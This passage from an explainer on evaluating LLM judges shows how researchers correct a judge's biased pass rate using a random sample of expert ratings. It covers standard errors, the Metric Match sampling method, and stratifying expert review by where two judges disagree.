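Planted errors are a useful second test because the researchers know the right answers. The test should cover each type of error separately, since a judge can do well on one and badly on another. In the Moscow study, for example, LLM judges performed poorly on hallucinations.

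### Correcting a judge with 200 expert ratings

A biased judge can still be useful if researchers measure the bias. Suppose a judge passes 90% of 5,000 generated reports. Experts also rate 200 of the reports, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 162 | 20 | 182 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

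The judge passed 91% of these reports and the experts passed 83%, so the judge's pass rate was 8 percentage points too high. The judge passed 90% of all 5,000 reports, and subtracting 8 points gives an estimated pass rate of 82%.

The uncertainty comes mainly from the 200 expert-rated reports. The standard error of the correction is

√((d − b²) / n)

where d is the share of reports on which the judge and the experts disagree (24 out of 200, or 0.12), b is the judge's bias (0.08) and n is the number of expert-rated reports. The result is 2.4 percentage points, and the judge's 5,000 verdicts add almost no further uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 77% to 87%. To halve its width, the experts would need to rate about 800 reports.

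Disagreements in both directions increase the uncertainty even when they cancel out in the average. In each of the first three rows below, the judge still passes 8 percentage points too many:

| Wrongly passed by the judge | Wrongly failed by the judge | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 4 | 2.4 points |
| 30 | 14 | 3.3 points |
| Experts' 200 ratings alone | – | 2.7 points |

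The 5,000 verdicts from the judge in the second row reduce the uncertainty only about as much as 40 more expert ratings would. The researchers would do better to ignore the judge in the third row and use the experts' 83%. Unell and colleagues mention a more general method, prediction-powered inference, which also combines a few human labels with many automated ones and calculates a valid confidence interval.

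A correction applies only to the kind of reports the experts sampled. If the judge passes 90% of reports from each of two models, but overstates the pass rate by 8 points for one and 3 points for the other, their corrected rates are 82% and 87%. Using the same correction for both would hide the difference. Each model needs its own random sample for expert review, especially if one belongs to the same family as the judge.

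The corrected rate also reflects the experts' standard, including their mistakes. If they overlook harmful errors, the true pass rate is below 82%.

Correcting the average doesn't make the judge's individual verdicts reliable. A corrected pass rate of 82% means about 900 of the 5,000 reports are faulty, but the judge rejected only 500. So at least 400 faulty reports passed, and the correction can't identify them.

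### Choosing which reports experts see

Researchers can save expert time by choosing the reports for the panel more carefully. *Metric Match*, by Unell and colleagues, presents a method for estimating how well a judge agrees with humans from as few human ratings as possible. Several other language models first score every text, which is cheap, and the method calculates how well the judge agrees with those models across the whole set. It then draws 20 random samples and picks the one in which this agreement is closest to the full-set value. Human raters then score only that sample.

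The method chooses a sample that represents the automated judge's agreement with other models, because that sample will probably also represent the judge's agreement with people. Across 15 sets of human ratings, it needed 32.5% fewer ratings than random sampling for the same average accuracy. In one medical example, it needed 25 ratings instead of 50. At five minutes per rating and $500 an hour, that saves $1,041.67.

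The method's advantage is an average over many trials, and it gave a more accurate estimate than random sampling in only 54% of them. It helped most with very small samples and was designed to estimate agreement, so it isn't a replacement for the random sample in the pass-rate correction.

For a pass rate, researchers can use a second judge to decide where expert ratings are most useful. Suppose the two judges agree on 80% of the 5,000 reports and disagree on the other 20%. The reports on which they disagree are probably harder, so the experts review more of them:

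| Reports | Share of all reports | Rated by experts | First judge passes too many by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges agree | 80% | 90 | 3 points |
| Judges disagree | 20% | 60 | 28 points |

The researchers have to weight each group by its share of all the reports. The judge's overall bias is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 28 = 8 percentage points, as before. Without the weights, the bias would appear to be 13 points and the estimated pass rate would fall to 77%. If the first judge is wrong about 5% of the reports in the first group and 40% in the second, these 150 expert ratings give about the same precision as 200 chosen purely at random.

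Experts still need to review some of the reports on which the judges agree, because the judges can all make the same mistake. In the translation study, both doctors considered the human-edited version better overall for ten reports where all three judges chose DeepSeek's. Experts who reviewed only the reports on which the judges disagreed would have missed these ten.
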